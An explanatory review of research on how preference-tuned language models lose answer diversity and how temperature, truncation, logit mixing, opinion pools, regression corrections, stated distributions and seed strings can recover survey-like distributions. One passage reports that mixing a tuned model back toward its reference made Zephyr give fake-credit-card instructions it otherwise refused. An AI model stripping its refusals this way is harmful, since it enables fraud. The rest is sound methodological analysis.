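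Slocum and colleagues saw something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after DPO. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, the model repeatedly called the doctor Amelia at a temperature of 1. At 1.4, the names and family relationships became more varied, but many stories contained non-words, and one printed example turns into fragments of code halfway through. On mathematics problems, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, the DPO model did badly in nearly every test even at a temperature of 1.2.

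Users can protect fluency by discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one. Three such truncation rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

Min-p keeps many words when many would fit and removes nearly all the others when only one would. Slocum and colleagues tried each rule up to the temperature beyond which responses were nearly always nonsense. That limit was 1.7 for top-p with $p = 0.9$, 2.5 for top-k with $k = 180$, and 4 for min-p with a fraction of 0.1.

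These rules protect the text, but they can also delete minority answers. In the first case above, the tuned model favors A by 25 to 1. If the software applies min-p at 0.1 before the temperature, it deletes B, and no temperature can bring B back. Top-p at 0.9 does the same, because A alone holds 96 percent. If the software applies min-p after the temperature, B survives as long as the flattened odds are no worse than 10 to 1. At a temperature of 4, this keeps any answer that started at 10,000 to 1 or better, but not one that started at a million to 1. A simulation that needs only an answer letter can avoid the problem by ignoring every token that isn't one of the options and rescaling the options' probabilities.

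### Temperatures chosen against human answers

Three studies compare model answers at different temperatures with human answers. The earliest, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024), found little gain from raising the temperature. It tested whether GPT-3.5 could reproduce the disagreement among people who had labelled texts as hateful, abusive or offensive. Pavlovic and Poesio took 101 texts from each of three datasets and asked the model for a yes or no ten times per text, at temperatures of almost 0, 0.8 and 2. They chose these temperatures in advance rather than fitting them to the data. The table shows the average total variation distance between the model's answers and the human labels.

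| Dataset | Texts on which all annotators agreed | Temperature near 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures bring the model's answers closer to people's. But their figures suggest that the highest temperature helped most where annotators disagreed most, and made the match worse where they nearly always agreed. The human shares are also rough estimates, since only two to eight people labelled each text.

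Meister and colleagues fitted the temperature to opinion data. Their prompts asked three models to answer as a demographic group would, and half of the conditions also included that group's real answers to five similar questions. For each dataset and type of prompt, they searched for the temperature that minimized total variation from the human answers. They used the same human answers to choose the temperature and to score it, so the results should overstate how well the method works. The next table shows the average total variation over all three datasets and for GlobalOpinionQA alone.

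| Model | All datasets, before | All datasets, fitted | GlobalOpinionQA, before | GlobalOpinionQA, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.484 | 0.303 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.442 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.455 | 0.491 |
| Uniform answer | 0.363 | | 0.486 | |

The two GPT models both beat the uniform answer, which is good evidence that raising the temperature can do more than flatten their distributions. Their token probabilities must have contained useful information about how the groups were divided, which the collapse had hidden.

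The Llama results are harder to interpret. A very high temperature would bring any model close to the uniform answer's 0.363, so the fitted score of 0.469 can't be the best that changing the temperature can achieve. On GlobalOpinionQA, the fitted temperature did worse than a temperature of 1, which should be impossible if the search included 1. The search may have covered too small a range, or the interface may have left some answers out of the probabilities it returned, and those answers would then have counted as zero at every temperature. Either way, these figures are weak evidence that Llama's probabilities held no useful information.

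Meister and colleagues also report that, on the same surveys, temperature cut the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama. These results look more impressive than the distances; GPT-4's answers were still 0.273 away from the population's on average. Calibration error is normally measured by grouping all the answers to which a model gives, say, 25 percent, and checking whether people choose them 25 percent of the time on average, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. On questions with four options, a uniform answer would get a perfect score, because the four shares always average 25 percent.

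*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) makes a more demanding comparison. It tests whether models could stand in for students when developers try out new exam questions. A useful simulation has to reproduce students' wrong answers as well, including which ones they choose most often. The study used 549 questions from a US national assessment in reading, history and economics, and 504 from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. Each question had four options, with published figures for the share of students who chose each one.

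They tested 18 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they read the probabilities of the four answer letters, repeated this with the options rotated so that each appeared once in every position, and averaged the results. They then fitted a separate temperature for each model and group of questions by minimizing the KL divergence from the share of students who chose each answer. They fitted and evaluated the temperatures on the same questions, which they say gives an upper bound.

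Larger models were more overconfident and needed higher temperatures. After correction, they matched the students more closely than smaller models did. But Säuberli and colleagues also tested a baseline that gives the correct option the same fixed share on every question, fitted in the same way, and divides the rest evenly. Only a few of the largest models beat it by a statistically significant margin, and only on the easiest set of Cambridge questions. Unlike the models, the baseline has the answer key. But the largest models usually picked the correct option too, so they mainly lacked information about the wrong ones. In one published example, the model gave almost no probability to a wrong option that many students chose.

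The models were also poor at telling hard questions from easy ones. On the easiest Cambridge set, the correlation between a model's probability for the correct option and the share of students who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. It was generally weaker elsewhere. In a related analysis of some fourth-grade history questions, the correlation was negative for certain models, meaning they tended to be more confident on questions that children found harder.

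These results may not carry over fully to surveys, because opinion questions have no correct answer. They do separate two problems that a collapsed model can have. Adjusting the temperature corrected the excess confidence but couldn't supply the missing ranking of the wrong answers. Preference tuning may not have caused the second problem, because Säuberli and colleagues found very similar results overall for base models, with the instruction-tuned versions slightly ahead.

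## Can adjusting the answer probabilities do what temperature cannot?

Temperature uses only the tuned model's own probabilities, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking of the answers. A correction that also uses a second model, usually the model before tuning, or survey answers from real people can change the ranking. Jo suggests that a temperature fitted to each question, with the true shares known, may be the best possible correction after training. That would be plausible if the tuned model were the only source of information.

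### Mixing a tuned model with its reference

Preference tuning changes the log probability of each answer by some amount. A user who has both the tuned model and the reference model can keep a fraction $\lambda$ of that change and discard the rest:

$$\ln p(y) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \lambda\left[\ln \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right] + c$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the result is the reference model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the tuned model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* so that developers could try different strengths of the KL penalty without training a new model for each.

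To see why $\lambda$ acts like a different penalty, start from the optimum of the tuning objective:

$$\pi_{\beta}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A model trained with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have the exponent $\lambda r(y)/\beta$ instead. The user doesn't need to know the reward, because the equation above already gives $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, up to a constant that cancels. Substituting that ratio gives

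$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

which is the same mixture as before. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ behaves like one trained at $\beta = 1$.

This is exact for whole responses if training reached its optimum. But when a model generates text, the software has to combine the two sets of logits one token at a time, as $\lambda z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{ref}}$, and rescale over the possible next tokens. This only approximates combining them over whole responses, for the same reason that token-level and whole-response temperature differ. The two methods give the same result when the answer is a single letter.

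If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, the mixture would be ordinary temperature scaling with $T = 1/\lambda$. Temperature scaling therefore pulls the tuned model's answer probabilities towards uniform, while mixing pulls them towards the reference model's.

In the running example, the reference model gives A 30 percent, the tuned model gives it 96 percent and 40 percent of the population holds it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 cancels the exponent of 10 on the raters' odds and leaves the reference model's odds alone:

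$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{3}{7} \times \left(1.5^{10}\right)^{0.1} = \frac{3}{7} \times 1.5 \approx 0.64$$

A now gets about 39 percent and B leads, as it does in the population. The total variation distance is 0.01. With a temperature of 10, A still led at 58 percent.

### When the reference model is a poor guide

That close match is partly luck, because the derivation gives no reason for the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to equal a population's odds. The table shows each method's total variation distance from the population for different populations and raters, with the reference model fixed at 30 percent for A and $\beta$ at 0.1.

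| Population holding A | Raters preferring A | Tuned model | Temperature of 10 | Mixture, λ = 0.1 | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

In the middle row, the raters share the population's views, and the mixture gives A only 22 percent because it counts the evidence against A twice, once from text frequencies and once from the raters. In the last row, most people hold A but seldom write about it. The mixture still gives A 39 percent, which is farther from the population's share than the uncorrected tuned model was. A $\lambda$ of 0.42 would give 70 percent, but finding that value requires already knowing the population's share. If only 20 percent of people held A, no $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 would match that share, because both models overstate A.

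So mixing can fix an order that tuning got wrong, but only if the reference model had it right. *SimBench* gives some evidence on when that is likely. Its base models are generally more accurate on questions where people disagree, and its tuned models on questions where people agree. This doesn't show that base models can predict which answers people choose, because a flat distribution will usually fit a divided population better than a collapsed one does, even if it ranks the answers badly. The benchmark also gets answer distributions from the two kinds of model in different ways. The pattern might still suggest a small $\lambda$ for divisive questions and a larger one for the rest, but a user who is simulating a survey may not know in advance which questions are divisive.

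The choice of earlier model as the reference also matters. Liu and colleagues' derivation uses the supervised fine-tuned model from which preference tuning starts. The Olmo 3 Think line that Karouzos and colleagues studied had already lost most of its diversity by that stage, so mixing with that reference could recover very little. Liu and colleagues note that a pretrained base model can serve as the reference instead. But then $\lambda$ also scales back the effects of supervised fine-tuning and no longer corresponds to a different KL penalty.

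None of their tests used survey data. They tested the theory most directly by comparing mixtures with models retrained at the corresponding penalty. The two performed similarly at summarizing Reddit posts for $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, with another language model as judge. The running example needs a $\lambda$ of 0.1, well below that range. They also asked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for help making a fake credit card. It gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and refused firmly at $\lambda = 1$, so a user who undoes tuning to recover minority opinions may also undo the refusals.

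Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids this, but performed worse in Liu and colleagues' tests. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also avoids running two models by training a single model to imitate the mixture, but this is no longer an inference-time method.

### Pooling several models or perspectives

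Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to any number of models. Their "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", or SLOP, adds up weighted scores:

$$\ln p(y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(y) + c$$

Each $s_i$ is either a language model's log probability for the answer or a reward model's score. The weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. With one reference model and one reward model, the first weight acts as an inverse temperature on the reference model and the second sets how strongly the reward shifts the result. If the pool contains a tuned model and its reference, temperature scaling uses weights of $1/T$ and $0$, and Liu and colleagues' mixture uses $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Setting the two weights freely could therefore flatten the reference model and scale back the tuning separately, which neither method can do alone.

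For long responses, the software draws many candidates from one model, scores them with every model in the pool and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its pooled score. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 labelled examples in each of two experiments. In the first, they paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward that was wrong at a chosen rate, and tested the pair on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. When the reward was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its fitted weight became negative, so the pool favoured answers that the reward scored low. In the second, they pooled four small language models on grade-school math problems, and the pool usually beat methods that picked the highest-scoring candidate.

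Both experiments fitted the weights to maximize accuracy, which rewards concentrating on one answer. On the math problems, always taking the top-scoring candidate worked even better than sampling from the pool. Simulating a survey would instead require fitting the weights to minimize the distance from the shares of people who chose each answer. The formula allows this, but these results don't show how well it would work.

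Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, pool several prompts to one model. For each perspective $a$, they add a passage of feedback to the prompt and record the model's distribution $p_a$. They also record its distribution without any passage, $p_0$. Their "pluralistic decoding" then combines them, with a constant that they set to 0.2:

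$$\ln p(y) = \sum_a H(p_a)\left[1.2\,\ln p_a(y) - 0.2\,\ln p_0(y)\right] + c$$

The bracket equals $\ln p_0 + 1.2(\ln p_a - \ln p_0)$, which is the earlier mixture with $\lambda = 1.2$. This setting increases each passage's effect on the log probabilities by a fifth. The entropy $H(p_a)$ gives more weight to perspectives from which the model spreads probability across several answers.

This formula has two weaknesses as a way to match a population. One is that the entropies it uses as weights don't sum to 1. Suppose that six perspectives, and the model without a passage, all split 60–40 between two answers. With entropy in bits, the weights total about 5.8 and the pooled split is 91–9. Unless the software rescales the weights, adding perspectives that agree makes the result narrower.

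The other weakness applies to SLOP as well. Adding log probabilities multiplies distributions together, but the distribution of a population made up of several groups is a weighted average of the groups' distributions. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a three-option question, one splitting 80, 19 and 1 percent and the other 1, 19 and 80. Together they split 40.5, 19 and 40.5. Multiplying the two distributions with a weight of one half each gives 24, 52 and 24, which makes the compromise option the most popular answer even though only 19 percent of people chose it.

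Luo and colleagues tested pluralistic decoding on GlobalOpinionQA and on detecting hate speech and misinformation. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with machine-written passages for the opinion questions. The Jensen-Shannon distance from human answers fell from 0.345 to 0.245 for Llama and from 0.414 to 0.239 for Gemma. These gains are substantial, but the baseline prompt had no passages and the new method added both the passages and the formula, so we can't tell from these results how much the formula contributed.

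In a separate experiment that isolates pluralistic decoding, Luo and colleagues represented each perspective with steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Pluralistic decoding left Llama's distance at 0.291 and raised Gemma's from 0.289 to 0.318. They also say that it did not change the models' output much in preliminary tests. The passages therefore probably produced most of the earlier improvement. Since base models haven't gone through preference tuning, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether the method can undo collapse.

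### Fitting a correction to human answers

Another way to correct a model's answers is to learn from survey results how they tend to go wrong. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, do this with a simple regression. Suppose a model's shares for four answers are 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent, and the human shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. Each answer gives one training pair, with the model's share first and the human share second: (60, 25), (20, 50), (20, 10) and (0, 15). The regression fits a curve to many such pairs to predict the human share from the model's share. For a new question, the researchers use the curve to predict the human share for each answer, then rescale the predictions to sum to 100 percent.

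Unlike temperature, the curve can give a share to an answer that the model gave exactly zero. But its only input is the model's probability for a single answer, so it can't adjust for the question, the group or the wording of the answer. In the example, the model gives 20 percent each to two answers that people chose 50 and 10 percent of the time, and the curve has to give both the same value. The curve could reverse the model's ranking of two answers, but it would then do the same wherever those two probabilities appear.

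Kambhatla and colleagues took 92 questions from three surveys, with 4,500 distributions of human answers from different groups. They tested 15 models and fitted a separate regression for each combination of survey, model, read-out and prompt type. They trained on 80 percent of the questions, tuned on 10 percent and tested on the rest. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance (scaled from 0 to 1), expressed as a percentage, so higher is better. The table shows averages across five models, using prompts that don't mention a group.

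| Survey | Questions | Repeated sampling, before | After | Stated distribution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor (science and health) | 14 | 65.1 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| OpinionQA | 38 | 72.5 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| World Values Survey | 40 | 54.3 | 81.1 | 74.6 | 81.1 |

Across all the settings tested, the regression correction improved 94.8 percent of the scores, by an average of 16.3 percent. The biggest gains were for repeated sampling, which used only five answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the correction was partly making up for a poor estimate of the model's answer probabilities.

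The gains for stated distributions are smaller and less even. On the Wellcome survey, most of the average gain comes from one small model, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 59.8 to 85.1. Claude 3.5, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 all got slightly worse.

The corrected answers may also no longer depend much on the model. On the World Values Survey, three Claude models scored between 44.3 and 75.7 before correction, depending on the model and the read-out. After correction, all nine combinations of model and read-out scored exactly 80.3, as did several Llama, Mistral and OLMo models. The most likely explanation is that the regression learned a flat line. One of the methods it could choose from, lasso regression, can set a slope to exactly zero. A flat line gives every answer the same share, which after rescaling is the uniform answer.

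This is an inference from the scores, and Kambhatla and colleagues don't draw it. Their main comparisons leave out the uniform answer's score, which would have confirmed or refuted it. If the uniform answer does score 80.3 on that survey, the average corrected score of 81.1 is less than a point better than an answer that ignores the model.

### Which groups gain, and does the correction transfer?

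When the models stated a distribution and the prompt didn't mention a group, the correction brought their answers closer to those of 74 percent of demographic groups on the Wellcome survey, 68 percent on OpinionQA and 78 percent on the World Values Survey. On the Wellcome survey, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America. Scores fell for some groups that the models already matched well, from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe. Kambhatla and colleagues caution that each group had only four to six test examples, so few of these differences are statistically significant.

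When the prompt doesn't name a group, the model gives essentially the same answer for everyone. The correction shifts that answer closer to some groups' answers and farther from others', so the gains for Central Africans don't mean that the models learned more about them. Fitting a separate correction to each group might avoid this trade-off. Kambhatla and colleagues expect this to help but leave it to future work.

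They divided the data by question, so the results in the table come from questions not used to fit the regression. But the same groups appeared in both sets. In a harder test, they fitted the regression on two surveys and applied it to the third, where the questions and many of the groups were new. The corrected answers beat the uncorrected ones in 92.8 percent of settings on OpinionQA, 90.6 percent on the World Values Survey and 85.5 percent on the Wellcome survey.

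This is good evidence that the correction transfers, but again it may be transferring very little. Many models scored exactly 88.4 on OpinionQA after the correction. Pulling an overconfident model towards the uniform answer will help on almost any survey and requires learning nothing about the people surveyed. Claude 3.5's stated distributions scored 91.7 on OpinionQA without any correction.

A flat or nearly flat curve would also explain why the regression needs so little data. The regression's error usually stopped falling after 1 to 10 full examples, each one group's complete distribution for one question. Kambhatla and colleagues tried putting five such examples in the prompt instead. For stated distributions with no group mentioned, this did nearly as well as a regression fitted to the same examples on two surveys, and better on OpinionQA, where it averaged 88.0 against the regression's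 86.3.

Training the model itself appears to need far more data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* needed roughly 3,000 individual answers before every model it tested came within 10 percent of the human level of diversity. But that count can't be compared directly with a count of full examples, because each full example summarizes the answers of a whole group of respondents. Ten full examples can easily represent a thousand people, and they are cheap only if someone has already run the survey.

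Anyone who has human answers to the question being simulated should also compare the correction with using those answers directly. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) includes this baseline and notes that earlier research often ignored it. The baseline is hard to beat even with a small sample. If the population splits 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the shares in a random sample of 50 people would typically differ from the true shares by about 0.09 in total variation, compared with 0.30 for the uniform answer. The case for a fitted correction is therefore strongest on questions that nobody has asked yet.

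### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tuned and reference logits | Logits from both models, with a shared vocabulary | None for a preset λ; survey shares to choose a good one |
| SLOP | Samples from one model, and every model's score for each candidate | About 200 labelled examples in the published tests |
| Pluralistic decoding | Logits, with one run per perspective and one without | A passage for each perspective |
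| Regression | Written answers only | At least 1 to 10 complete distributions |

Mixing is mostly limited to open models, since it needs logits from two versions of the same model. The regression works with any chatbot, including those that don't provide probabilities.

All four methods leave the language model's weights unchanged, but a fitted correction is also a trained model, though usually a very small one. A temperature or a $\lambda$ is one number, while the regression can be a random forest of up to 250 decision trees. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* describes a method, AAE, that trains a small probability model to map a language model's output to human answers.

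The correction's inputs matter more than its number of parameters. If its only input is the language model's probabilities, it can rescale them but has no other way to learn which answers people prefer. If it also takes the question or the group as input, it can learn the population's views directly, and the language model's probabilities become one input among several. A correction fitted to the published totals for the same question can match them even if the language model's probabilities carry no information about them. This can be checked by replacing the language model's distributions with uniform ones, refitting the correction and measuring how much the score drops. If the score barely changes, the match to the population comes almost entirely from the survey data and the correction.

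## Can a model state a distribution it fails to sample?

Temperature adjustments and fitted corrections mostly start from the probabilities a model gives each answer, which may be a poor guide to what it has learned about a population. Meister and colleagues found early evidence of this when they compared three ways of getting a distribution from the same models: token probabilities, 30 answers written in one response, and a stated distribution. The table shows the average total variation distance from human answers for each method.

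| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3 Opus | | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Every stated distribution beat the uniform answer, which scored 0.363, but none of the raw token probabilities did. All five models were less accurate when they wrote a sequence than when they stated percentages, by 9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 44 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The sequence's length explains little of this gap, because a model that writes all 30 answers together can plan the proportions, and rounding four shares to multiples of 1/30 introduces an error of at most about 0.03.

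### One answer in 200 calls

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, then asked for a single answer in each of 200 calls at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The model evidently used the instruction only to pick the more likely answer. When they told it to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it gave the same permitted number in all 200 calls.

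Asking the model for a 70–30 split made its answers less varied. The instruction widened the gap between the logits of the top two answers from 6.5 nats to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Producing the 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17. On other targets, the gap ranged from 3.75 nats to more than 16.

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight prompts asked for a single answer, with help such as 20 worked examples, a report of the model's measured bias or instructions to reason step by step. Their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution, as a list of 20 answers or as percentages from which ordinary software drew 200 answers. Both had an average error of 0.03.

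The prompt contained the target distribution, so the model only had to repeat it. This makes the contrast between stating and sampling less impressive, but it also means that ignorance of the distribution can't explain the sampling failure.

One of the eight failed prompts used a textbook algorithm in which the model picks a random number between 0 and 1, then answers A if it is at most 0.70 and B otherwise. GPT-4o's numbers on this target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time without making an arithmetic mistake. It is bad at picking random numbers in general. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent.

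The lists weren't random either, since ten separate lists for the same target came out in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.966. The model was producing items in the right proportions, which it can do only if the list has several items. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the model again failed to sample from the target distribution.

Some newer models have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 calls for a random integer, and gave the same answer every time on five of six targets that required variety. GPT-5.4 did better, giving the more likely answer 77 percent of the time on the 70–30 target, but it picked one number 46 percent of the time when asked to choose evenly among five. Both models were accurate to within 0.05 when describing each target they were given.

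### How much of this comes from tuning?

In OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Olmo family, the average sampling error rose at every training stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, whereas in the Olmo 3 Think line, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the lost variety.

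Part of that rise could come from the prompts, because the base model saw three worked examples and the tuned ones didn't. Jang and colleagues ruled this out as the main cause with a second experiment. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights, added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model, and kept the prompt fixed:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

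| Models | α = 0 (base) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (tuned) | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to fine-tuned | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Training the released model further made sampling even worse. However, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code had an error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's 0.203. This is good evidence that instruction-focused tuning causes much of the failure, though it doesn't identify which part of the tuning is responsible. The base models also sampled poorly, missing both uneven five-way targets by more than 0.20 in all three families that Jang and colleagues compared.

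### Real survey questions

It is a harder test to match a population when the prompt doesn't give the share of people who chose each answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales and asked GPT-4o each one as 100 different personas, built from the race, sex, age, education, income and party of Pew respondents. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. A single call that asked for the population's percentages, with no persona, came closer, at 0.22.

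The personas lacked variation between calls. Of 100 pairs of a persona and a question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Rebuilding the personas to match the people who had answered each question still left an error of 0.48, so the wrong mix of personas doesn't explain the gap. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also had higher errors for pooled personas (0.44 to 0.53) than for stated distributions (0.24 to 0.29).

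Stated distributions also did better than pooled personas on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, with an average error of 0.34 against 0.49. Choosing the questions this way biases the comparison against stated distributions.

### Varying the prompt instead of the model

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, which one set of percentages can't provide. For these, Jang and colleagues propose changing the prompt at random between calls. Each call uses one of four orders for the answer options, one of three wordings of the question and one of three positions for the persona, such as the system message or the user's message. This gives 36 combinations and requires no extra calls.

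The error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order achieved 60 percent of the improvement, and changing only the wording achieved 56 percent. Changing both achieved 99 percent, so the persona's position hardly mattered. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words achieved 13 percent.

Almost any added spread will improve a collapsed distribution, so Jang and colleagues ran three tests of whether the new variation had any structure:

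- Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. Pure noise should blur such differences.
- The gap between the parties' answers followed the real gap more closely. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the gap had the right direction on 76 percent of questions instead of 64 percent.
- In an open model, Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers moved closer to the model's own stated distribution, from a distance of 0.51 to 0.29. They stayed farther from uniform, at 0.36.

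The first two tests are encouraging but small. The second uses 25 questions, so the improvement in direction amounts to three questions. The third can't distinguish structure from noise. Suppose a model states 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent but always answers A. If half its answers became random, its shares would be 62.5 percent for A and 12.5 percent for each of the others. The distance from its stated distribution would fall from 0.45 to 0.10, while its distance from uniform would be 0.375, so the model would pass the test through added noise alone.

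A score of 0.36 is about what the uniform answer got on Meister and colleagues' questions, although the two question sets differ. Varying the prompt is an easy improvement for anyone who must simulate individuals, but whether one person's answers should vary in this way is a separate question.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues use stated probabilities to get more varied text. Their method, verbalized sampling, works as follows:

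1. The user asks for several responses at once, each with a probability, for example five jokes about coffee.
2. The model writes the five jokes and a number beside each.
3. Software keeps all five if the user wants a varied set. If the user needs only one, it draws one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. The user repeats the call until there are enough responses.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to whatever prompt it receives. It would therefore answer "tell me a joke" with one stereotyped joke but give several when asked for a distribution, because the most typical reply to that request contains several. A user can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, which pushes the model towards less common ones.

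Verbalized sampling increased diversity on poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time. It kept 67 percent of the base model's diversity on poems in Tulu 3 70B after DPO, while direct prompting kept 24 percent. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

The stated probabilities may contribute little to these gains, because the diversity scores count every candidate equally. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), direct prompting averaged 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. The gap between the last two methods was larger for poems, where the plain request averaged 2.07 and verbalized sampling 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from verbalized sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, verbalized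 sampling covered 93.8 percent of the valid ones for Llama 8B, compared with 92.4 percent for a plain request. For GPT-4o, it covered 87.2 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for a plain request.

These are measures of spread. In the closest match to a distribution that Zhang and colleagues report, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to name US states with probabilities, and its answers closely matched how often each state appears in a collection of training text. That is the wrong target for a survey, because those frequencies are a poor guide to how often people would name each state. For survey questions, the method amounts to asking the model to state a distribution, and Jang and colleagues measured nearly the same error for the two approaches, 0.23 and 0.22.

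### Can a model supply its own randomness?

Because the model is poor at choosing random numbers, Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, have it first write a random string and then turn that string into an answer by a method it chooses. The version of the prompt printed in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a string of exactly 16 characters.

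The model often adds up the characters' standard numeric codes and takes a remainder. For a short string such as "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which sum to 243 and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 10. If remainders 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, this string gives A, and the overall split would be 70–30 if each remainder were equally likely.

The sum can be nearly random even when each character is not. For a prime number $M$ of equally likely answers and $n$ independent characters, Misaki and Akiba prove that the bias is at most

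$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the $i$-th character's remainder and a uniform one. With five answers, 16 characters and a distance of 0.3 for each, the bound is about 0.0003. Characters written by a language model aren't independent, but a second proof allows for correlations if the model uses a suitable hash function, a more thorough way to scramble the string into a number.

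The next table shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (using natural logarithms) over ten runs of 100 answers. The nine-way target assigns 36 percent to one answer and 8 percent to each of the others.

| Model | 30–70 coin, plain prompt | With seed string | Nine-way, plain prompt | With seed string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
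| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Random number generator | 0.002 | | 0.014 | |

GPT-4o's first score is exactly what it would get by always answering tails, the same collapse that Jang and colleagues saw. With the seed string, it was typically off by about 13 percentage points, while the two reasoning models came close to a real random number generator. Jang and colleagues' claim that step-by-step algorithms cannot fix sampling is therefore too strong. Their algorithm used one number the model picked, whereas the seed string combines many characters.

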